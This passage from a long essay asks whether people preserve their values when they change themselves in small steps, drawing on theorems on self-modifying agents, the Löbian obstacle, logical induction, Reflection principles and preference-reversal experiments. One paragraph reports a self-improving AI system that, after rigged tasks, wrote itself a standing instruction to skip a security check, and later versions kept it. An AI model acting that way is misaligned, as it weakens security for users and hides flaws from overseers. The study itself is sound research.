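An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still optimises that function perfectly. Theorem 16 then applies to the wrong function, and every successor acts as well by that function as the first policy did. The agent repeats its original error without adding to it. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99. It may take the worse action every time, losing 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9. This equals the general upper limit on the loss, $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the agent's utility function, here 0.01. The limit has a factor of 2 because the agent can both underrate the best plan and overrate the one it picks.

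Wrong beliefs do more damage, because errors accumulate along a forecast. If each predicted step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 69-step forecast has about a 50 per cent chance of containing an error. But an agent with wrong beliefs makes a new forecast at each step from what has actually happened, so it is no worse off at step 1,000 than at step 1. With our numbers, an agent that chooses suboptimally can lose more than this agent only from step 50 onwards.

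Impatience can be worse. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.95 and the agent uses 0.9. The formula of Tětek and colleagues implies that it could lose about 8.5 out of a possible 20. In the worst case, it takes everything available for about seven steps and gives up everything afterwards, while a patient agent would do the reverse. So a constant loss may still be large, and a person can lose nearly half of what she could have had through impatience, even if her goals never drift.

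When an agent has several of these flaws at once, the limits add up, and only the part due to suboptimal choices grows. People make all four kinds of mistake. So the guarantee that a realistic agent's thousandth policy will be as good as its first does not hold for people, even if they foresee their changes and judge them by their present goals.

### Paying Gandhi to change slowly

A thought experiment in Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) describes something similar in human terms. Gandhi has refused the pill that would make him a murderer. Now somebody offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very peaceful, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives. He accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

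Gandhi might decide on reflection to take five pills and stop, because he is sure he would still act on his pacifism at 95 per cent of its original strength. But after five pills he cares slightly less about pacifism, so 90 per cent seems fine to him. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5 per cent more murderous, he will end up killing everyone he meets.

As in Theorem 7, Gandhi accepts a small loss and ends up with an enormous one. But the agent in Theorem 7 may lose everything as judged by a fixed standard, whereas Gandhi's own standard changes with every pill, so each new Gandhi is willing to give up another 5 per cent. Gandhi is also paid for the change itself, which violates the assumption of modification-independence. Even a Gandhi who never made a mistake might gain by taking a few pills.

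A Gandhi who made no mistakes would not slide all the way, however. He would foresee that his successors would keep accepting pills, so he would refuse the first one unless he had a way to stop. He therefore slides all the way only if he makes a mistake. He might treat each offer as the last, failing to foresee his own later choices. Or the pills might come once a year and he might discount the future by a factor of 0.9 per year, so that murders 67 years away have less than a thousandth of their full weight. Theorem 7 describes his ruin only in the second case.

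Alexander finds the same pattern in an evening of computer games. He means to stop at midnight, but at midnight he wants ten more minutes, and at ten past he wants ten more. He blames *hyperbolic discounting*, which means caring much more about the next few minutes than about later ones, and caring almost equally about all the later ones. His goals are the same at dawn as they were at midnight. So ending up somewhere she once wanted to avoid does not by itself show that a person's values changed.

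### Limits set in advance

Alexander's remedy is a *Schelling fence*, a dividing line that a person picks in advance and commits to defending. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he did not trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth.

The limit helps because it is measured from the original Gandhi, so he can lose 5 per cent only once. Without it, he could lose 5 per cent, then another 5 per cent from there, and so on. The clause that Miller and colleagues proposed for their paperclip maximiser works the same way.

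Whether the limit holds then depends on who enforces it. An oath holds only if the later Gandhi still cares about oaths. The arrangement with the friend is safer, because the friend has not taken any pills, but it still requires the later Gandhi to want his possessions more than another million dollars. Alexander notes that the later Gandhi will also be eager to set a new limit at 90 per cent. A limit is therefore most reliable when it depends on something the change will not affect.

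In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) describes an agent that ranks its goals strictly, with deference to humans at the top and its ordinary task at the bottom. No gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer, so each violation is a large loss. If one violation loses the agent 1 unit and it tolerates an average loss of 0.01, it can commit a violation at most one time in a hundred. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the size of the agent's errors. He also proves a bound for agents that plan imperfectly over many steps and create successors. These results do not contradict Theorem 7, which lets the agent trade any loss against any other. People who treat a promise as binding no matter what they lose by keeping it behave a little like Nayebi's agent, as long as they keep ranking the promise first.

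Tětek and colleagues doubt that an agent in their model would benefit from knowing how error-prone it is, because its reasoning about its own errors would contain the same errors. Gandhi's arrangement with his friend avoids part of this problem. Gandhi has to reason well only once, before his values change, and after that his friend enforces the arrangement.

The harder problem for the woman with the assistant is knowing where to set the limit. Each of Gandhi's pills comes with a percentage, but her own changes don't. She could resolve in January never to stop visiting her sister, and either of them would notice if she broke the resolution. If she resolved instead to become no more than 5 per cent less ambitious, nobody could check whether she had kept to it.

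### How well the results fit people

Theorem 7 describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say their results do not mean that every such agent will do this badly. To reach the limit, an agent has to pick exactly the wrong list of policies. They suggest that a model with random errors, where large ones are rare, would need a significantly different analysis. People's mistakes are presumably more like that, and some would cancel out. So the theorem removes a guarantee, but it does not predict that people's values will decay exponentially.

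Existing AI systems offer only indirect evidence about what usually happens. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents worked from written statements of values. In one experiment, they could edit these statements after each round. Agents that valued openness still scored highest on average and those that valued conservation scored lowest, but the range of average scores across the six groups was a third as wide as when the values were fixed. The edited statements also became longer and more specific to the task. This looks more like convergence on what the work required than like decay. But the scores measured success at the task, so an agent could score well while abandoning the values it started with.

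The model also lets the agent install a policy that behaves perfectly for 66 steps and then stops trying, which no person can do to herself. Tětek and colleagues reply that an agent with limited means may achieve nearly unlimited change over a long period, and careers and marriages do eventually change people a great deal. But when a person changes in many small steps, each intermediate self has a chance to object, though Gandhi's case shows that it may not do so.

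The model also assumes that nobody can correct the agent. This makes it too pessimistic about people, because friends and relatives may tell a person that she has changed. But that protection can weaken. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that changes which improve an agent's expected performance can also damage its ability to learn from later feedback. For example, a manager who stops reading complaints gets more done this month but learns less about what she is doing wrong.

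Flaws can also outlast the conditions that produced them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites both its working agent and its own method of improvement. Some rigged test tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on clean tests. Nothing in the description suggests that the flaw grew exponentially.

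Tětek and colleagues assume, as Everitt and colleagues did, that the agent knows which policy each of its actions will install. Of their assumptions, this one fits people worst. The agent may choose a bad successor, but it always knows which one it is choosing. The woman with the assistant did not know she was choosing a successor, and none of the four mistakes describes her. Her utility function and patience may have been fine, and her beliefs may have been accurate, since beliefs in this model cover only what the agent will observe. Tětek and colleagues use "ignorant" for an agent with wrong beliefs about its environment. She is closer to the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues, which does not account for changes to itself when it plans.

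Any behaviour falls short of the best by some amount ε, so we could call her year a suboptimal choice, but ε need not be small. If she could lose nearly everything at step 1, Theorem 7 puts no useful limit on her loss.

The four mistakes also leave out a person who is slightly wrong about how each change will affect her. Suppose she believes that each change leaves her as she was, when in fact it makes her act 1 per cent worse by her original values. After 69 changes she acts only half as well as she did at the start. This can happen even if she doesn't discount the future at all, and she would approve of every step. Real errors would be less regular, and some changes would make her act better. But if people tend to underestimate how much they will change, their errors lean in one direction, and we have no particular reason to expect them to cancel out.

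## When should an agent trust the judgement of its future self?

Someone who changes herself in many small steps has to rely, at each step, on the judgement of the person the earlier steps produced. This is a problem even if her goals never change, because an agent can keep the same goals and still doubt that its future self will reason well.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another, which may be its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. By this definition, the woman with the assistant trusts her December self if in January she would not want to alter that self, even if she could.

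### Löb's theorem

The oldest results on this kind of trust concern agents that act only on proofs. Let $T$ be a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and write $\Box P$ for the statement "$T$ proves $P$". Anyone who relies on $T$ presumably believes $\Box P \to P$, that if $T$ proves $P$ then $P$ is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that $T$ itself can prove this only about sentences it already proves:

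$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that is equivalent, within $T$, to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$".

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$.
2. If $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L$, because it can check its own proof. From $L$ and $\Box L$ it gets $P$. $T$ can follow this reasoning too, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box P$.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give $\Box L \to P$.
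4. But $\Box L \to P$ is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ has now proved $L$, and therefore also $\Box L$.
5. From $\Box L$ and $\Box L \to P$, $T$ proves $P$.

Let $P$ be a falsehood such as 0 = 1. If $T$ could prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in $T$, it would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A *tiling* agent approves building agents very similar to itself, which approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

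Suppose an agent takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The successor will do $b$ only if $T$ proves "$b$ is safe", so the agent must prove, for every $b$ the successor might choose, that if $T$ proves "$b$ is safe", then $b$ is safe. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this only for actions it already proves safe. The agent therefore cannot give the general approval, even though the successor is as careful as the agent. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

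The agent could avoid the problem by checking each of the successor's actions in advance, but then it would gain little from having a successor. Someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would already play just as well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require an agent to trust a successor without knowing in detail what it will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later called this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

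There are several ways around the obstacle, each with a drawback.

- The agent can use a stronger proof system than its successor's, one that proves the successor's system sound. But every generation then has to reason with a weaker system than the last, and an agent that starts with a hundred levels runs out after a hundred successors.
- It can approve the successor's procedure instead of its results, by proving only that the successor will not act without a proof in $T$. This works, but it ties all later generations to $T$, so they can never adopt a better system.
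- It can use a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that lets a program look ahead to the output of any program, including itself. *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 project proposal by Abram Demski, objects that such an agent can simply foresee what its successor will do, so the device does not explain trust without foresight.
- It can reason with probabilities instead of proofs.

### Self-trust in logical induction

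The best-developed probabilistic approach is logical induction. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe a program that gives mathematical sentences probabilities and revises those probabilities daily. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The program is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits at its prices.

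A logical inductor does not expect its later beliefs to be higher or lower, on average, than its present ones, but this alone does not amount to trust. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that is 50 per cent sure of a sentence and certain that it will later believe the sentence if it is false and reject it if it is true. Its expected later belief is still 50 per cent.

They therefore prove something stronger. In the version from their earlier paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), the inductor assigns a sentence a probability of at least 95 per cent, given that it will later assign that sentence more than 95 per cent. This holds even if the probability it now assigns without that condition is low.

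The exception is a sentence such as "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 50 per cent". If the inductor learns that its future self will give the sentence exactly 50 per cent, it can infer that the sentence is false, so it should not defer. The theorem avoids this problem by letting the inductor know its future probabilities only approximately. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the inductor may take a very long time to reach that point.

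### Work since 2024

Demski has since given up on the proof-based approach, because probabilistic results look strong enough and their workarounds are less suspicious. He and his colleagues study agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before knowing its situation.

The main example shows how an agent can distrust its future self even when its goals stay the same. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being disposed to pay is worth 45 dollars on average. After heads, paying only loses money, and under most decision theories the agent should refuse. An agent that follows one of these theories would therefore want to commit its later self to paying before the coin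 is flipped, even though both selves want only money. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it doesn't need to make that commitment.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. The agent needs to know what rule its later self will follow, but not which actions that rule will pick. It must also be able to judge how good its best later action will be before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call the assumption rather strong. They also assume that the world is "fair", meaning that nothing rewards or punishes an agent for how it thinks, only for what it does. This assumption resembles modification-independence and fails for people for the same reason, because others respond to what they can make out of our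 motives.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note from 2026, relaxes the chess assumption. If the agent's estimate is off by at most ε, modifying itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. As the agent learns, the average error shrinks towards zero. The result still requires either that the agent keeps exploring or that there is a restriction on how its choices in different situations depend on each other.

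The 2025 theorems treat self-modifying actions as a separate class with certain and known effects. In *Understanding trust project update* (2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action may disrupt the agent's reasoning. This change brings the theory closer to the situation of people such as the woman who opens an app to read the news.

Demski's current project models human intellectual progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS. Demski is studying when one inductor should trust the other.

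### Do people face the obstacle?

People trust their later judgement because of experience, and that trust is fallible, so Löb's theorem does not bind them directly. A person going to university, for example, does not first prove a theorem about her future self. The theorem might matter to someone who had to be almost certain about each of a great many changes. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining her, a billion changes would almost certainly ruin her, and ordinary human reasoning seldom gets the risk lower than that. But this situation fits an uploaded mind that rapidly edits itself better than it fits anyone alive.

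Logical inductors generally trust their future beliefs, but it remains an open question whether a person who learned what they will believe later should believe it now. Philosophers worked on this question for decades before it reached AI safety.

### The Reflection principle

In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person should say yes. Writing Cr for *credence*, the degree of confidence a person has in a claim, his principle of Reflection is

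$$\mathrm{Cr}_{\text{now}}(A \mid \mathrm{Cr}_{\text{later}}(A) = r) = r$$

If you learn that next week you will be 80 per cent confident of rain on Sunday, you should be 80 per cent confident today.

Van Fraassen's argument used a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to a person but together guarantee a loss. Suppose you are 50 per cent confident of some claim and know that you will be 95 per cent confident tomorrow. Today you would accept 50 cents from a bookmaker for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Tomorrow you would buy it back for 95 cents, losing 45 cents whether or not the claim is true.

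David Christensen replied with a case in which deferring would be absurd. You have just taken a drug that makes people confident they can fly. You know that in an hour you will be sure you can fly, but you should not be sure of it now. As for the bookmaker, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Briggs 'Distorted Reflection'* attributes to Christensen the view that a person's beliefs today need not be consistent with her beliefs tomorrow. A husband and wife who disagree about a claim could together lose 45 cents in the same way without either being irrational.

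Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disable his judgement. He defended a more general principle, this time without relying on Dutch books. His defence has to be read alongside his view, as described in *Reflections on reflection* (1994), that stating a credence is making a commitment, much like a promise, and not merely describing yourself. This view makes Reflection more attractive, since it seems odd to commit yourself to an opinion while announcing that you will drop it. But Ulysses seems to have been right to distrust his future judgement and have himself tied to the mast.

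R. A. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009) keeps the principle but adds a condition. Under the resulting *Qualified Reflection*, you should defer to your later credence only if you are certain that you will reach it by conditionalizing on true evidence, which means updating by the rules of probability on something you have really learned. This handles the drug case and also forgetting, for which Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) proposes a separate principle that looks backwards. Since hardly anyone is certain of their future rationality, Briggs also gives a version for everyone else, in which you take your later credence and subtract the distortion you expect in it.

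Huttegger (2024) proves a kind of converse in *Superconditioning*. A shift from one set of credences to several possible later ones can be represented as learning from evidence if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. So if a person can predict that a year of conversations will, on average, leave her more confident of some claim, the change in her confidence cannot all be learning.

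### Being persuaded by an assistant

Suppose the woman is 50 per cent sure that it would be right to report a colleague. She plans to talk it over with her assistant tonight and expects it to argue for reporting. If it persuades her, how much should that raise her confidence that reporting is right?

That depends on how often the assistant would persuade her if reporting were right, compared with how often it would if reporting were wrong. If it would persuade her either way, being persuaded is no evidence and she should stay at 50 per cent. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the act is right and 30 per cent when it is not, then

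$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

and she should go to 75 per cent. The same formula gives the other cases here.

| Persuades her if right | Persuades her if wrong | Credence if persuaded | Credence if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | (never happens) |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

If an assistant persuades someone almost every time, being persuaded gives her almost no information, but if it usually fails, she has reason to take it seriously when it succeeds. An experiment that measures only how often an AI system changes people's minds therefore leaves out the number she needs.

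In the 90 and 30 case she has a 60 per cent chance of being persuaded, and her possible later credences average 50 per cent (0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 12.5), as Reflection requires. But people who are talked into something usually end up more than 75 per cent sure of it. If she knows that she would be 95 per cent sure afterwards, 20 of those points are distortion in Briggs's sense, and she should subtract them now, because she will not want to later.

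Repetition makes this worse. Three independent conversations of this quality would justify 96 per cent confidence if all of them persuaded her. But three evenings of the same arguments from the same assistant are not independent. The second and third may add almost no evidence, and she has to allow for that herself.

### Letting a later self decide

She might still do well to let her persuaded self decide. Suppose a correct report is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and keeping quiet 0. If she decides tonight, before the conversation, her expected result is 0 either way. If she reports only when persuaded, it is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.3, even though her later self will be overconfident. But if a wrong report is worth −5, her later self, who will be 95 per cent confident, will still report, and the expected result is 0.45 − 0.75 = −0.3. She would then do better to keep quiet, or to decide in advance how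 sure she must be to report.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) build a theory of deference on this idea in *Deference Done Better*. They show that Reflection, which requires you to match an expert's credences, becomes inconsistent when the expert is modest, meaning less than certain of deserving deference. Most sensible people are modest in this sense. Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring to use their opinions rather than your own for any decision. This is equivalent to *total trust*, which means that if you learn the expert expects a quantity to be at least some amount, you expect at least that amount too. *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure of something. You would not adopt her 75 per cent, but you may still do better letting her choose than choosing yourself, whatever the stakes. The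 woman can't say the same of her persuaded self, because she would rather decide now when the stakes are high.

All this assumes that the two selves want the same things. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. The paper is about people and AI systems, but its mathematics requires only someone who delegates and someone who decides. Herrmann and colleagues prove that you should hand over every decision in a rich enough range only if learning the other's beliefs and values would bring your preferences into line with theirs. If the range is limited, you can reasonably delegate despite a good deal of disagreement. For example, people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more. Similarly, the woman could reasonably leave next year's decisions about her sister to her future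 self, while doubting that self's decisions about her career.

### Deferring to later desires

Reflection also has a counterpart for desires. Frank Arntzenius, in *No Regrets* (2008), argued that a rational agent should not be able to foresee that it will come to prefer a different option. In his example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins Mary 1 or loses her 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins her 2 or loses her 1. She prefers to bet on the Yankees, which gains her 0.7 on average, while betting on the Red Sox loses her 0.7. Then a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her next bet. If she will win, she would rather win 2 than 1, and if she will lose, she would rather lose 1 than 2. So on one standard decision theory she will want to bet on the Red Sox whatever she hears, and she knows this beforehand. Arntzenius counts this foreseeable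 change of preference against the theory.

Mary wants money throughout and changes only her view of how to get it. The principle seems right for instrumental desires like these, but it fails for final goals. Gandhi knows that after taking the pill he will want to kill people, and if he had to want now what he will want then, he would have no reason to refuse the pill. An agent that deferred to its later goals in this way would be close to the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which is content with any goal it can satisfy.

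One could try to repair the principle as Briggs did, and defer only to later desires that come from learning, but this requires that there be something to learn. The figures of 90 and 30 per cent are meaningful because reporting the colleague is either right or not, which depends largely on ordinary facts such as whether he took the money. Whether hens should matter more to the woman than her promotion may be different, because philosophers disagree about whether such questions have true answers. If this one has none, the rate at which the assistant persuades her when the answer is yes is undefined, and the formula cannot be applied.

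She could use another standard instead, such as what she would conclude after a month away from the assistant with the best arguments on both sides. The percentages would then mean something again, and she might even be able to estimate them. But she would need a reason to defer to that conclusion, and after a year of nightly conversations, the assistant has already partly shaped the person who would reach it.

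Persuading someone of a claim can also make the claim true. Demski notes in *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) that his model leaves this out. Suppose the assistant convinces her that she would love teaching, and because she is convinced, she throws herself into it and comes to love it. The calculation treats her being persuaded as a sign of a fact that was already settled, but here the fact was partly a result of the persuasion.

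## Do people have a utility function that could be preserved?

The theorems on goal preservation start from an agent that already has a utility function. We can always assign one to a person, but only in a way that makes the theorems empty. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy π, however odd, is the best policy for some utility function, such as this one:

$$u^{\pi} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the latest action is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

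For any policy π, there is a utility function under which an agent that follows π earns 1 at every step and no other policy can do better. Everitt and colleagues use this function to show that an agent can bring about any change in its policy by changing its utility function.

We can define a person's utility function so that their values never count as changing. As we saw, a single unchanged policy can describe the whole year of the woman with the assistant. If her utility function rewards her for following that policy, she got the maximum utility all year and her values never changed. Gandhi would also keep his values if he swallowed the murder pill, because he would turn out to have wanted peace before the pill and killing after it. If nobody can fail to preserve their goals, we learn nothing from the claim that people preserve them.

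The theorems are informative only if the claim that a person has a particular utility function could turn out false. The function has to rank outcomes on some basis other than which ones the person's actions led to. It also has to rank every pair of options. The ranking should not depend on how we ask about it, and it should stay fixed long enough for us to judge December's actions by January's ranking. People fall short of all these requirements, but of some more than others.

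### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In three experiments, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a version they ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One pair of bets was:

- a safe bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24;
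- a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But 87 per cent of the players who chose the safe bet then asked a higher price for the long shot. No single utility function can produce both answers, because these players ranked the safe bet higher when choosing and the long shot higher when pricing.

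Suppose a player prefers a safe bet to a long shot, but values the safe bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. She can lose money without playing either bet. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 12 chips, lets her swap it for the safe bet, and then buys the safe bet from her for 8. She again holds neither bet, but has 4 fewer chips. Slovic reports that some people kept to their answers even so.

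The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments, but the reversals persisted under their controls. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People seldom have all of these conditions when they make decisions about careers or families.

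Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that only 10 per cent of preference reversals involved circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the other 90 per cent, choosing and pricing gave different rankings, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. Slovic attributes this to naming a price in dollars, which draws attention to the dollar amounts. When the prizes were non-monetary, such as a cinema pass or a dinner, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Kim, Seligman and Kable tracked eye movements and found that people looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when bidding.

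Michel Regenwetter and colleagues have defended people's consistency further, arguing that clear violations of transitivity (the rule that forbids such circles) are rare. Violations are hard to identify partly because choices can form a circle over many trials even when each one comes from a consistent ranking. Suppose that each time someone chooses, she uses one of three rankings at random: A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B. Over many trials, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so her majority choices form a circle.

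This defence supports transitivity, but the theorems also require a fixed ranking. A person whose ranking varies from one occasion to the next is consistent each time but has no fixed ranking to preserve.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Stable answers can also be misleading evidence of a utility function. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed six products to 55 business students. For each product, they asked whether the student would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most the student would pay. The answers could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

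Unfamiliarity with the product doesn't seem to explain this. In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise before naming the payment they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. If an offer falls inside the range, an irrelevant factor may settle the decision, which the person then treats as a precedent. Someone who has agreed to pay 25 dollars for an ordinary wine will pay at least 25 for a better one. A person who remembered all her choices and wanted to be consistent would never violate transitivity, even if her first choice was arbitrary.

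In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe a middle position that they think most researchers hold: consumers construct their preferences when a kind of choice is new to them. This seems right, and it makes preservation possible once the preferences have settled. But an agent that preserves them will protect a preference that arose by accident as firmly as any other. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

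However, the price someone would pay for a keyboard is very different from a value. Someone may have no idea what a bottle of wine is worth to her but be quite certain that she would not betray a friend. The experiments are strong evidence against people having a utility function that covers everything, but much weaker evidence against their having a few firm commitments.

### Who should get the kidney?

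Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested judgements closer to values. Participants read about two hypothetical patients and decided which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats.

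Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models matched slightly less closely the further apart the sessions were, with a correlation of −0.12.

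They then divided people at the median on both measures:

| Answers to repeated questions | Fitted model | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | relied on fewer features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | changed how much each feature counted |

Because the divisions are at the median, the table cannot tell us how many people are unstable in any absolute sense.

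The people who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues stress that the choices alone do not show which explanation is right. An AI system that learns someone's values should follow changes that come from working out what matters and ignore those that come from tiredness.

They conclude that the instability is not just random noise, since it depends on how hard people found the question, but this probably does not rule noise out. A person with a fixed utility function whose attention wandered would also change her answer most often when the two patients were nearly tied. Someone who answered at random 20 per cent of the time would depart from her usual answer 10 per cent of the time, which is well within the range they found. The result is compatible with fixed moral values and careless answers, as well as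 with values that change within a fortnight.

### Opposite values, same behaviour

More data of this kind would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: a reward function $R$, which plays the part of a utility function, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Someone watching sees only the resulting policy:

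$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs of planner and reward function give the same policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so the problem would remain after a lifetime of observation.

One alternative is especially awkward. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

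$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

So a woman who loves her sister and acts competently on that love behaves exactly like a woman who hates her sister and reliably does the opposite of what would satisfy her hatred.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot reject the second story, absurd as it seems, by preferring the simpler one, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Turning one story into the other takes only two minus signs, so the programs have almost the same length. The simplest stories are useless. Any program that produces a pair also produces the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into a story about a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex, or about a perfectly rational person whose only wish is to do whatever she does. That wish is the trivial utility function from Everitt and colleagues. Armstrong and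 Mindermann conjecture, and argue informally, that a realistic account of someone's biases needs far more detail, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls a bet from a confident opponent, Bob. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites, but either explains the call. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob, provided we knew what its variables stood for.

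The same ambiguity affects changes in values. If someone behaves differently after an outside influence, she may still be rational but have different goals, or she may have the same goals and now act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations can fit everything she does. They propose defining an AI system as *overriding* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where she acts badly by that function. But applying this definition requires knowing the function first. The definition also counts a system as overriding her if it merely fails to make her perfectly rational, and they admit that it does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

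People do read each other's values, usually with some success. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which were not learned from observation alone. One might be that people usually mean what they say when they are calm. If we grant that, we can ask the woman whether she has come to care about hens for their own sake. The rough check of imagining that she stopped believing a fact about hens relies on a similar assumption, that people respond sensibly to losing a belief. These assumptions are reasonable, but our conclusions about her values then depend partly on them and not only on what we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that reordering questions changes how people describe their own values.

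### Options that a person cannot rank

So far we have looked for a complete ranking and had trouble finding one. A person may also simply not have one. Suppose the woman is considering three options:

- A: the promotion;
- A-minus: the same promotion with 100 pounds a year less;
- B: a quieter job near her sister.

She prefers the promotion (A) to the same promotion minus 100 pounds (A-minus). She cannot rank A against B, and taking away 100 pounds does not help her decide, so she cannot rank A-minus against B either.

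This differs from thinking A and B equally good. If she thought they were equal, she would think anything worse than A was also worse than B, and a difference of 100 pounds would be enough to make her prefer one. Her preferences are *incomplete*, so no utility function fits them. A utility function would have to give B a higher number than A, a lower number, or the same number, and she doesn't rank them in any of these ways.

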